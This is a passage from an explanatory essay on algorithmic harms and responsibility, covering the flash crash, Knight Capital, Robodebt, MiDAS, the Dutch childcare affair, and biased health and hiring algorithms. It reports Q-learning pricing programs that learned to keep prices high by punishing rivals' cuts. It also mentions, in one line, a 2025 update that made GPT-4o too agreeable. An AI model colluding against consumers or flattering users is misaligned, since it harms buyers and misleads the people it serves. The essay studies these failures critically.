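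CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, immediately defended the fund, pointing out that it accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes and sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. Both figures are compatible with the joint report, but the first is a poor measure of the fund's influence because so much of the trading consisted of the same contracts going back and forth. Trading by investors who meant to keep their positions is a more useful comparison. Between 2:32 and 2:45, they sold over 80,000 contracts, about 30,000 more than they bought. The fund's program alone sold about 35,000. This doesn't prove that the market would have held up without the fund, but it suggests that the sale mattered.

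Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) conclude in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse. Using records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade, they found that these firms tended to take the last contracts available at a given price just before the price moved. The joint report's similar account is not fully independent support, because the regulators based part of it on an early version of this research.

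In 2015, American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash. He had used a program to place very large orders to sell E-minis, always a few steps above the current price, and to move them whenever the market came close. This practice, called spoofing, is meant to make other traders believe that a wave of selling is coming. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), the program modified these orders more than 81,000 times on the day of the crash, and they made up 20 to 29% of all waiting orders to sell. Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between selling and buying orders, and the court ordered him to pay more than $38 million.

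His admission does not show that he caused the crash. He cancelled the program's orders at 2:40, about a minute before the steepest fall began. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined every order in the E-mini market, timed to the millisecond, and found that order imbalances so far from the current price had little or no relationship to later price movements. They thought it "highly unlikely" that Sarao had caused the crash, and they thought nobody, including him, could have foreseen it from what he was doing. They preferred the regulators' original explanation.

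They were less sure about the recovery. Reports of share trades had been arriving later and later during the fall, and when the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label them as late. Prices began to rise at about that time, which was also just after the five-second pause. Traders may have come back because they could trust the data again. The regulators had considered delayed data and did not think it was the main cause of the crash.

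Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen studied the firms that buy in one market and sell in another whenever prices differ. Yueshen explained in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that this trading broke down shortly before prices collapsed, which left the fund selling to a small local group of buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen estimated that the poor prices cost the fund between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, and Yueshen called it a victim of the crash. He also wrote that the true cause remained unknown. The crash can't be reproduced, and outsiders have never seen the code of most of the programs involved, but the fund's sale in a fragile market is still the best-supported explanation.

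Sarao is the only participant a court found to have acted dishonestly. He intended to mislead other traders for profit, but there is no sign that he wanted a crash.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost over $460 million through mistakes inside its own systems, unlike the flash crash, in which one firm's program affected other firms' programs. The details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order Knight accepted in a settlement without admitting or denying the findings.

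Knight's router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to different exchanges. It had once included a feature called Power Peg. A counter tracked how many shares Power Peg had bought or sold and stopped it when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg would still stop.

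In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a programme the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch for small investors. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order that tells the software which feature to run. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the work.

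When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending small orders after the customer already had the shares, because the part of Knight's system that recorded completed orders did not pass this information to the router. In 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, about 19,000 per order. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without having them, with losses of roughly $10 million a minute.

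Knight's staff might have prevented this. From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30. After that, senior staff could see a very large position building up in an account that was supposed to hold no more than $2 million. But Knight's monitoring screen did not display that limit, and the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders.

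The technology team then made the problem worse. Suspecting the new code, they removed it from the seven servers where it was working. Power Peg was still on those servers too, and incoming orders now activated it there. The team's guess was reasonable under pressure, and a test without live orders would probably have exposed the mistake in minutes, but they tried the change while Knight was still connected to the market and processing live orders.

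Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The company fixed that problem but did not ask whether other systems could send bad orders. The SEC thought a written rule requiring a simple double-check of the new code could have prevented the August losses.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what SEC (2013) announced as its first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to the markets. The order found that Knight had broken the rules "willfully", which in this area of law means only that the person with the duty knows what they are doing, even if they do not know that they are breaking a rule. The regulator therefore did not have to find that any person or program had meant to buy the shares.

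### Programs that learn to keep prices high

All of these programs followed rules that people had written. *The Making of a Fly* became expensive because nobody had thought about how two such rules would combine. A more difficult possibility is that learning programs discover on their own that high prices are profitable, and keep prices high.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this in a simulated market. Their programs used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation it can be in, here the prices that the competitors charged recently, and a column for every price it could charge next. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit that would follow, with later profits counting for less. After charging a price and seeing the result, the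 program updates one cell:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

The number α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profit counts. Suppose the old estimate is 100, the current profit is 12, the best estimate in the next situation is also 100, α is 0.1 and δ is 0.95. The new estimate is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (12 + 95), or 100.7. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate but occasionally picks one at random, so that it also learns about prices it has not tried.

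In the basic version, two identical sellers repeatedly set prices at the same time. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each choice of settings, continuing each one until the programs' behaviour stabilised. The programs had no instruction to cooperate, no means of communicating and no prior knowledge of the market, yet they reached prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below the monopoly price. With three or four sellers, prices were lower but still substantially above the competitive level.

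Economists reserve the word "collusion" for prices that sellers maintain through reward and punishment, so high prices alone are weak evidence of it. In an earlier study by other researchers, learning programs produced high prices even when they could not remember what their rivals had done, which suggests that they had failed to learn how to compete. Calvano and colleagues therefore examined what happened after one program cut its price. The other cut its price too, which removed the gain from undercutting, and over several rounds both returned to the old level. The programs had learned this pattern only because it earned more profit over time.

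The experiments needed hundreds of thousands of rounds. Completing 300,000 rounds would take more than 800 years at one price change a day, or about seven months at one a minute. *Artificial Collusion*, a critical study of the same kind of program, argues that Q-learning finds collusive strategies only over periods too long to matter to a business. It also objects that the simulated competitors are committed to using the same algorithm and start it at the same moment, which real rivals would have little reason to do without some understanding between them. Calvano and colleagues acknowledged that learning takes a long time and described their work as a proof of concept, but noted that prices start to rise well before the learning period ends.

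German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017, provide some evidence from a real market. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020), Assad, Clark and colleagues could not see which stations had bought the software, so they searched Germany's detailed pump price data for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals. Profit margins at stations that seemed to have adopted the software rose by about 9% on average, but did not rise at those with no local competitor. Where there were exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by about 28% if both did.

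The most informative result is that stations without competitors did not gain. They should have if the software had merely been better at judging what drivers would pay. Margins also took about a year to rise, which would fit learning. But the researchers had to infer who was using the software and could not inspect the code, so they could not show that any program had learned to punish price cuts.

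A program like the ones in the experiments chooses a price partly for its effect on the rival's next price. Neither bookseller's rule did this, so such a program has more agency, though only in a narrow sense. Whether this amounts to an intention to collude depends on which test of intention one accepts. The owner may not have intended to collude, and may only have asked for more profit.

### Why competition law looks for an agreement

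Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Two petrol station owners who agree to raise their prices break this law even if they never act on the agreement. They generally don't break it if each watches the other's prices and matches any increase, although drivers still pay more. If two pricing programs learn to do the same, they have made no promise and exchanged no messages, so prosecutors may find no agreement to charge.

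Courts have a practical reason for insisting on an agreement, because a judge can order competitors to stop meeting but can hardly order a shopkeeper to ignore a nearby shop's prices. This reason is weaker for software, because a court can order a company to change the data its program receives.

RealPage, a Texas company, sells landlords software that recommends rents. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued it, alleging that it used confidential rent and lease data from competing landlords to produce recommendations for all of them. RealPage denied breaking the law and said that landlords were free to reject its recommendations. The case fit the Sherman Act more easily than a case about two Q-learning programs would, because the landlords had signed contracts with RealPage and knowingly given it their data.

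In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage that included no fine and no admission of wrongdoing. RealPage could train its models on competitors' private data only if the data were at least 12 months old, and could not use competitors' private data of any age to calculate a recommendation. It would also have to accept a court-appointed monitor. These terms regulate the program's inputs and do not address anyone's intent.

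Competitors do not break the law merely by sharing a supplier. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had each licensed the same pricing software. On appeal, the guests who sued no longer argued that the hotels had agreed with one another, and the software did not pool the hotels' confidential data. State legislatures have begun to write more specific rules. In October 2025 New York banned landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates prices among competing owners. A California law that took effect in January 2026 covers shared pricing algorithms in any industry. The law still requires an agreement or coercion, but makes it easier for someone alleging an agreement to get a case started.

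### Whose knowledge counts: Quoine v B2C2

In a Singapore dispute, judges had to ask directly what a trading program's owner knew. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange there, and B2C2, a trading company, used a program that continuously offered to buy and sell on it. In April 2017 Quoine changed part of its system without making the matching changes elsewhere, which cut off the program that supplied its market with prices from other exchanges. Most of the offers on the market disappeared.

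Quoine's software then calculated that two customers who had traded with borrowed money could no longer cover their loans. It automatically sold their bitcoin for ether, another cryptocurrency, at the best price available. The only offers left came from B2C2. B2C2's program had too little market data to calculate a price, so it used a fallback that its programmer, Max Boonen, had written for that case: about 10 bitcoin for one ether, around 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether that would normally have brought in about 12. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

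Under the contract law that Singapore inherited from England, a person who makes a fundamental mistake about the terms of a deal can escape it if the other side knew about the mistake. Here programs had made the contracts without the knowledge of the people involved. In 2020, four of the five judges in the Court of Appeal held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so its behaviour reflected what Boonen had in mind when he wrote it. The judges asked whether he had written the fallback price knowing that only someone mistaken would ever accept it, and in order to take advantage of that person. They concluded that he had not, because he had meant the price to protect B2C2 when data ran short. They also thought that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about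 the terms of the contract. Quoine had therefore broken its contract by reversing the trades.

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, disagreed. He thought it made little sense to look for knowledge at the time of programming, when nobody could have known about this particular failure. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. He believed such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, so B2C2 should not have kept the windfall.

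The majority's approach lets traders rely on a completed deal without worrying about how it will look the next day. But a human trader at B2C2 would have noticed a price 250 times too high, so B2C2 was better off in court for having used a program. Mance's test avoids rewarding this. It also doesn't depend on finding a person who had the relevant thought beforehand, which will matter more with programs that learn. Boonen chose the figure of 10 himself, whereas someone who sets up a Q-learning program chooses α, δ and the list of possible prices, and learns which of those prices the program charges only by running it. The trial judge in the Quoine case had suggested that the law might have to develop for computers that could be said to have a mind of their own. But a trained Q-learning program that no longer experiments is as deterministic as Boonen's, so the majority's reasoning runs into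 difficulty well before anyone needs to decide whether a computer has a mind.

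## Government systems that wrongly accused and billed people, 2013 to 2026

In the Quoine case, the judges could ask what one programmer had been thinking. That is rarely possible with a government benefits system, where ministers set savings targets, officials design a rule, lawyers advise on it and contractors write the code. Such systems in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands led officials to demand money from many thousands of people who did not owe it. Most of the harm came from rules that people had chosen and from how officials responded to complaints, though there were also some coding faults.

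### How income averaging created false debts

Australia pays income support through a service called Centrelink. By law, the amount depends on what a person actually earns each fortnight, so that people get help in the fortnights when they have no work. The tax office, however, may know only what an employer paid someone over a whole year. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had compared its records with the tax office's for years. Where they differed most, a compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Officers did about 20,000 of these reviews a year.

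Australia's Robodebt scheme began with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, explained the method in an overview that appears in a law blog post, barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). If a recipient did not explain a discrepancy in their income records, the software divided the total income reported by the employer evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, and treated the result as the person's actual income.

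Suppose someone earns $1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses the job, and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits, truthfully reporting no earnings. The employer has recorded the job as lasting the whole year.

1. The tax record shows 13 × $1,000 = $13,000.
2. The software divides this by 26 and assigns $500 to every fortnight.
3. In each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, the person reported $0 and the software has $500, so it infers $6,500 of hidden earnings.
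4. The software recalculates the benefit. To keep the sums simple, imagine that a recipient may earn $100 a fortnight freely and then loses 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. An income of $500 would reduce the benefit by $200, which makes a debt of $2,600 over 13 fortnights.
5. A 10% penalty, which the department called a recovery fee, brings the bill to $2,860.

The person owes nothing. Every figure was accurate, and the arithmetic was correct. If the employer had given the exact dates of the job, the software would have spread the $13,000 over the right 13 fortnights and found no debt. Employers only had to report the financial year, so whether this worker received a bill depended on how precisely the employer had filled in the form.

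Averaged income was a reliable proxy for fortnightly income only for people with steady pay. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, analysed government data from the period for the Royal Commission. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he found that almost nobody who worked while on these payments had completely stable earnings. Many people also received payments for only part of a year, like the worker in the example.

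The online system also sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it could count the same wages twice when it failed to match an employer's name in two records. Programmers could have fixed these faults, but the scheme would still have been unlawful because it used averaging.

### Recipients had to prove they owed nothing

People could avoid averaging by showing what they had actually earned, but the department asked about jobs from as long as five years earlier, and its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business. The designers left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

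Many people never saw the letters, which went to old addresses or to online accounts they no longer checked. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of recipients made contact, so the department had reason to expect that many people would not respond. Others logged in and confirmed the employer's yearly total because it was correct. The system did not warn them that it would use this answer to average their income and bill them. By 27 January 2017, according to the department's figures, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

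The department was by then sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as its officers had previously handled in a year. Some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) describes people who fell into extreme debt or went without food, and some who died by suicide.

### What Australian officials knew

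Officials had warnings before the scheme began and throughout its life. The Royal Commission's overview includes these:

| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which made welfare policy, advised that averaging might not fit the law. Policy staff added that the debts might be wrong. | A February 2015 briefing told ministers that the law would have to change. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet said it would not, and left out averaging. |
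| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, told the minister that averaging was producing inaccurate debts. | Ministers defended the scheme and criticised people who complained. |
| During the scheme | Members of an appeals tribunal cancelled debts because averaging alone could not prove them. | The department dealt with those cases individually and carried on averaging. |
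| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice said that averaging was not permissible. | Officials never had the draft made final and did not act on it. |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said averages could not establish a debt without other evidence. | In November the government stopped raising debts on averages alone. |

An outside check also failed. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked whether the scheme was legal. Officials supplied new in-house advice that supported averaging as a last resort but cited no law. When the Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 document and falsely said the department had since changed the scheme to deal with the problem. The Ombudsman then reported that the scheme's rules reflected the law, and ministers cited that report as proof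 whenever anyone objected.

The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which concluded in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officers of the other department while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and that Serena Wilson, a former deputy secretary, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found that the other four, including former prime minister Scott Morrison, had not acted corruptly. The investigators referred nobody for prosecution because some of the admissions they had obtained were inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

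Both findings of intention are about misleading other officials, not about wanting to bill people for debts they did not owe.

### What Australia paid

In 2020 the government promised to refund or cancel every debt that relied on averaging. It repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. A $112 million class action settlement followed in June 2021, covering interest rather than distress (Human Rights Law Centre, *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*).

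That settlement came before the Royal Commission exposed how much officials knew, and the claimants' lawyers later went back to court. On 23 June 2026 a judge approved another $475 million in compensation. About 125,000 people had registered, so payments would average $3,800. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who choose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

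SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That is close to the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements, so most of it seems to be money the government had no right to demand. In the 2015 budget, the government had expected the package containing Robodebt to save $1.7 billion.

### MiDAS and automatic findings of fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) went further than Robodebt by accusing people of fraud. Michigan introduced it in October 2013 to handle unemployment claims. Malik, Viljanen and colleagues (2022) report in *Dynamics of Social Harms in an Algorithmic Context* that it replaced a 30-year-old computer system and 400 employees who had reviewed claims and looked into discrepancies.

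MiDAS compared what claimants had said with what employers had reported, which was wages by the quarter. The software could spread a quarter's wages evenly over its 13 weeks, the same mistake Robodebt made over a longer period. A person who earned $1,000 a week for six weeks and was then out of work would appear to have earned about $462 in every week, including the seven weeks on benefits.

The system then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they had stopped using after finding a job. One question was whether they had intentionally given false information. If the claimant did not answer within about ten days, the software could issue a finding of fraud without an employee looking at the case. Michigan's penalty for fraud was up to four times the disputed benefits, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

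Fraud requires an intention to deceive, so an employee who suspected it would need some reason to think the claimant had lied. MiDAS had no understanding of intention, but it could flag a claimant for fraud based on a discrepancy and an unanswered message, because its designers had given it a rule that treated a failure to reply as proof of guilt.

Malik and colleagues cite an early estimate that 85% of the fraud findings were wrong. The state later re-examined 22,427 findings that MiDAS had made on its own and concluded that about 93% did not involve fraud. In cases where an employee took some part, the error rate was about 44%, which is still terrible. Human involvement seems to have reduced errors a great deal, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

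Correction was slow partly because the number of accusations overwhelmed the staff who conducted appeal hearings, and a confusing procedure discouraged people from appealing. Michigan restored human review of fraud cases and changed its law. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek money from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process, which includes notice and a fair chance to respond before the government takes property. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year. Because the claim was about missing safeguards, claimants did not have to prove that anyone had meant to accuse innocent people.

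### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Software had a narrower role in the Dutch childcare benefits affair than in the Michigan case, although people often blame the Dutch affair on an algorithm. The Dutch tax authority pays parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and settles the amount afterwards. Parents must pay a share of the cost themselves. For years, the authority interpreted the law to mean that a parent who could not prove full payment of that share had no right to any of the benefit. If a family received €8,000 but could prove it had paid only €1,800 of its €2,000 share, the authority could demand the whole €8,000 back. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until October 2019.

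The authority also used a risk-scoring model, trained on earlier applications, to score new ones for the likelihood of errors or fraud. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch data protection authority later found to be unlawful and discriminatory. An official manually checked the applications with the highest scores but received no explanation of the scores, so it was hard to tell whether there was anything to find.

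The model affected which parents came under scrutiny, but officials also chose targets in other ways, and the model did not decide how much a parent had to repay. In 2014 officials stopped payments to more than 200 families because the families used a childminding agency under suspicion, without establishing that each family had done anything wrong. Officials also labelled many parents as having acted intentionally or with gross negligence, and refused them the repayment plans that other debtors could get. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax authority, advised that it had treated the agency's parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her managers did not follow the advice.

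A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice and criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the following month. Parents whom the authority recognised as victims became entitled to at least €30,000.

The repayment rule would still have ruined many of the families that officials checked if the tax authority had never used a model. Under a milder rule, a family with a high score might have owed €200. The harm was so severe because of the law and the officials, and the model is part of the reason more of it fell on people without Dutch nationality.

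The childcare benefits system is easy to confuse with SyRI, another Dutch system, which linked citizens' data to predict who might commit fraud. In a 2020 case that was not about childcare benefits, a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI violated the European Convention on Human Rights, as Scientific American's *The Harm That Data Do* recounts.

### Whether these harms were unintended

The false debts were unintended in the sense that nobody has shown that the people responsible for these systems wanted to bill innocent people for its own sake. But "unintended" usually also implies that the result was a surprise, which becomes less accurate as warnings accumulate.

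The Model Penal Code's categories make the difference clearer, although they come from American criminal law and no court has applied them to Robodebt. An official who knew of the 2014 legal advice and continued anyway would be more like the reckless driver near the school than the inattentive one. By early 2017, the Australian press was widely reporting wrong debts. An official who read those reports might not have known that any particular debt was false, but with tens of thousands of new letters going out, could be practically certain that some would be wrong. That is close to what the Code calls acting knowingly. Showing that a particular official had this awareness would require separate evidence.

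A Senate committee pointed out that the harder it was for people to prove their income, the more money the department collected through Robodebt. False debts that people paid counted towards the savings target just as real ones did. Officials would probably have noticed the averaging problem much sooner if it had cost the government money by accidentally paying people too much.

In all three countries, shifting the burden of proof to citizens let each government say that people had been given a chance to respond, and treat a missing payslip or an unread message as the citizen's failure. The designers intended to shift the burden, though they may not have intended the result in any individual case.

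### Whether it is right to blame the algorithm

Some critics think that talking about rogue algorithms lets officials off too easily, and Robodebt gives them a strong argument. Its basic calculation, dividing a number by 26, can be done without a computer. In 2015 the department ran a manual version in which employees handled the cases, and it also used the tax office's figures to raise debts when people did not respond. The central injustice therefore predated the online system. An Australian minister who blamed a computer for Robodebt would be making the opposite mistake to one made with cars and aircraft, where people blamed the operator for a machine's failure.

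Malik and colleagues accept that such technology may not create new kinds of harm, but they argue that it changes how far harm spreads and who suffers it. A clerk who misunderstands a rule gets some cases wrong, and a colleague may notice, whereas a configuration mistake in MiDAS applied to every claimant at once. Automation also removed the employees who might have phoned a claimant and learned that they had been out of work.

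Both arguments seem right, and they support each other. Automation made a bad rule far more harmful, and people chose to automate. In Australia, the department's savings forecast depended on removing its staff from most cases, so the loss of human checks was part of the plan. The plan did not work as intended, because the online system was so poor that the department had to bring in many temporary workers to answer enquiries.

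Keeping a person in the process does little good if they have no authority to change the result. In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. After the state introduced its program, the nurses helped people fill in a questionnaire and the program set the hours. Australia now uses a similar tool to decide how much home care older people receive. The Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research organisation, warned that the tool often underestimated people's needs and that assessors were not allowed to correct the result, according to *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a November 2026 report by the Vietnamese news outlet Tin Tức TTXVN.

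### How organisations come to abandon a harmful system

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when critics want an organisation to stop using a faulty system rather than repair it, as engineers usually do. The study collected 40 cases from around the world, including hiring tools, chatbots, police software and benefits systems. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the systems, mostly after putting them into use.

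The researchers drew up a timeline for each case and found six recurring phases, which they call discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. People notice harm and begin to object, gather evidence about the system, publicise it and confront the organisation, which eventually decides what to do and may shut the system down. The phases can repeat or overlap. Some organisations abandoned their systems within hours of discovering the harm, while others took years.

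Robodebt is an example of how an organisation can delay this process. Newspapers were widely reporting wrong debts by January 2017, but the government kept raising debts on averages alone for almost three more years. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so people who received bills could not easily learn that others had successfully challenged the same calculation. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department used other evidence to reduce it to zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. In a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, the court declared that averages alone could not prove a debt.

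Intimidation may have slowed things further. Dan Nicholson of Victoria Legal Aid, which took the scheme to court, told Scientific American that people were reluctant to come forward after the department gave a critic's private details to the press. Campaigners set up a website called Not My Debt, where people could tell their stories anonymously and see that their problem was common.

Arkansas also kept using its program long after people had discovered the harm. Seven recipients sued with the help of Legal Aid of Arkansas, and six of them had lost more than 30% of their weekly care hours. In May 2018, after the lawsuit exposed the program's errors, a judge ordered the state to stop using it. The state refused, and gave up the program later that year only after the judge found the state in contempt of court.

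Johnson and colleagues chose cases with many public documents, so their figures do not show how often campaigns succeed in general, and campaigns that failed quietly are probably missing. They also suspect that organisations had private reasons for giving up, such as shareholder pressure or disappointing financial forecasts. Robodebt had saved far less than promised by the time it ended, but the more direct cause of its end was the Solicitor-General's advice that the government could not defend averaging in court.

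## Learned systems that optimised the wrong measure, from 2014

Australian officials chose income averaging for Robodebt, and anyone who read the scheme's rules could have found the mistake. A learned system may have no such rule because, as Hilbert explains in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), its developers give the computer data and a goal, and the computer works out the procedure.

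The goal has to be a number that training can raise or lower, such as how many e-mails a spam filter puts in the wrong folder. The most important mistakes developers make are now in choosing that number and the training examples. Training favours whatever procedure scores best, even one the developers would have rejected if they had seen it written down.

### How a useful proxy can fail

Call the thing people care about V and the proxy P. The system picks the option with the highest P, although people would prefer the one with the highest V. The difference between them is an error, E, so that

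P = V + E

Suppose a website has six posts to choose from and picks the one that will attract the most comments. This favours posts that readers would, on reflection, give a high mark out of ten, but it also favours posts that attract comments for other reasons.

| Post | V (reader's mark) | P (comments) | E (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| D | 7 | 8 | 1 |
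| E | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| F | 2 | 12 | 10 |

Comments are a reasonable guide to quality here. Better posts mostly get more comments, and the correlation between P and V is about 0.42, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Post F is the exception, perhaps because it insults half its readers, who then reply in the comments.

If the site shows all six posts, the average mark is 4.3. If it shows only the three with the most comments, the average rises to 5.7. Showing only the top two brings it down to 5, and showing only the top one brings it down to 2, which is worse than picking a post at random. Selecting posts by comments helps the reader up to a point, then does harm as the selection gets stricter. People often call this Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

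The post with the most comments can also be the best one, as it would be if E were 1 for every post. The danger comes from options with a low V and a very large E, and a system that searches through more options is more likely to find one. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025) estimates that Twitter's users create about 400 million posts a day and each read only a few hundred, so only a tiny fraction of posts is selected for each user.

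Wiener's bottle factory had the same problem, though its owner set the goal directly. Chatbot developers faced it again in 2025, when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o too agreeable.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Many American health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex illnesses. These programmes are expensive, so software helps to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

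The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective, which outsiders can rarely examine in commercial software. They also had the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm predicted a patient's total medical costs for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme. It also prompted doctors to consider enrolling any patient above the 55th percentile.

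Among patients whose scores were at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

Yet the algorithm did what its developers had trained it to do, which was to predict cost. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059, so the predictions were about equally good for both. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, but some would have found it harder to get to a doctor or take time off work. The researchers also point to discrimination and distrust of the health system. In an earlier trial, Black patients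 accepted more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

Here, V in the formula is need, P is cost, and E was lower for Black patients, so they tended to get lower scores than other patients who were equally ill. This did not require the extreme selection that picked out post F, and the gap in illness between Black patients and others with the same score appeared throughout the range.

To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by repeatedly replacing a healthier White patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, until patients on either side were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second figure is widely quoted, but it describes a simulated ideal, not the result of a working repair.

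A more practical test was to train new algorithms that differed only in their label, the outcome an algorithm is trained to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21% when it was the avoidable cost of emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic illnesses that flared up. But the group selected for predicted cost accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for the group selected for predicted illness, so a hospital concerned only with spending would have had a reason to keep the old label.

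Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the most predicted illness from the same score groups.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a label that combined health with cost, this excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

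Nobody has suggested that the manufacturer wanted to disadvantage Black patients. Insurers already record costs precisely, the programme was partly meant to save money, and the rest of the industry also predicted costs. A developer who checked only the accuracy of the cost predictions would have found nothing wrong.

### Amazon's hiring tool

Amazon had a related problem when it tried to automate recruitment. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, is based on accounts from five anonymous people who knew the project. In 2014 Amazon formed a team in Edinburgh to build software that would give job applicants one to five stars. The team made 500 models for different jobs and places, and trained them on patterns in the résumés Amazon had received over ten years, most of which came from men.

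By 2015 the company had realised that the tool was not treating men and women equally for software and other technical jobs. It gave lower scores to résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two women's colleges. Skills that most applicants shared, such as programming languages, had little effect on the score. Verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", raised it.

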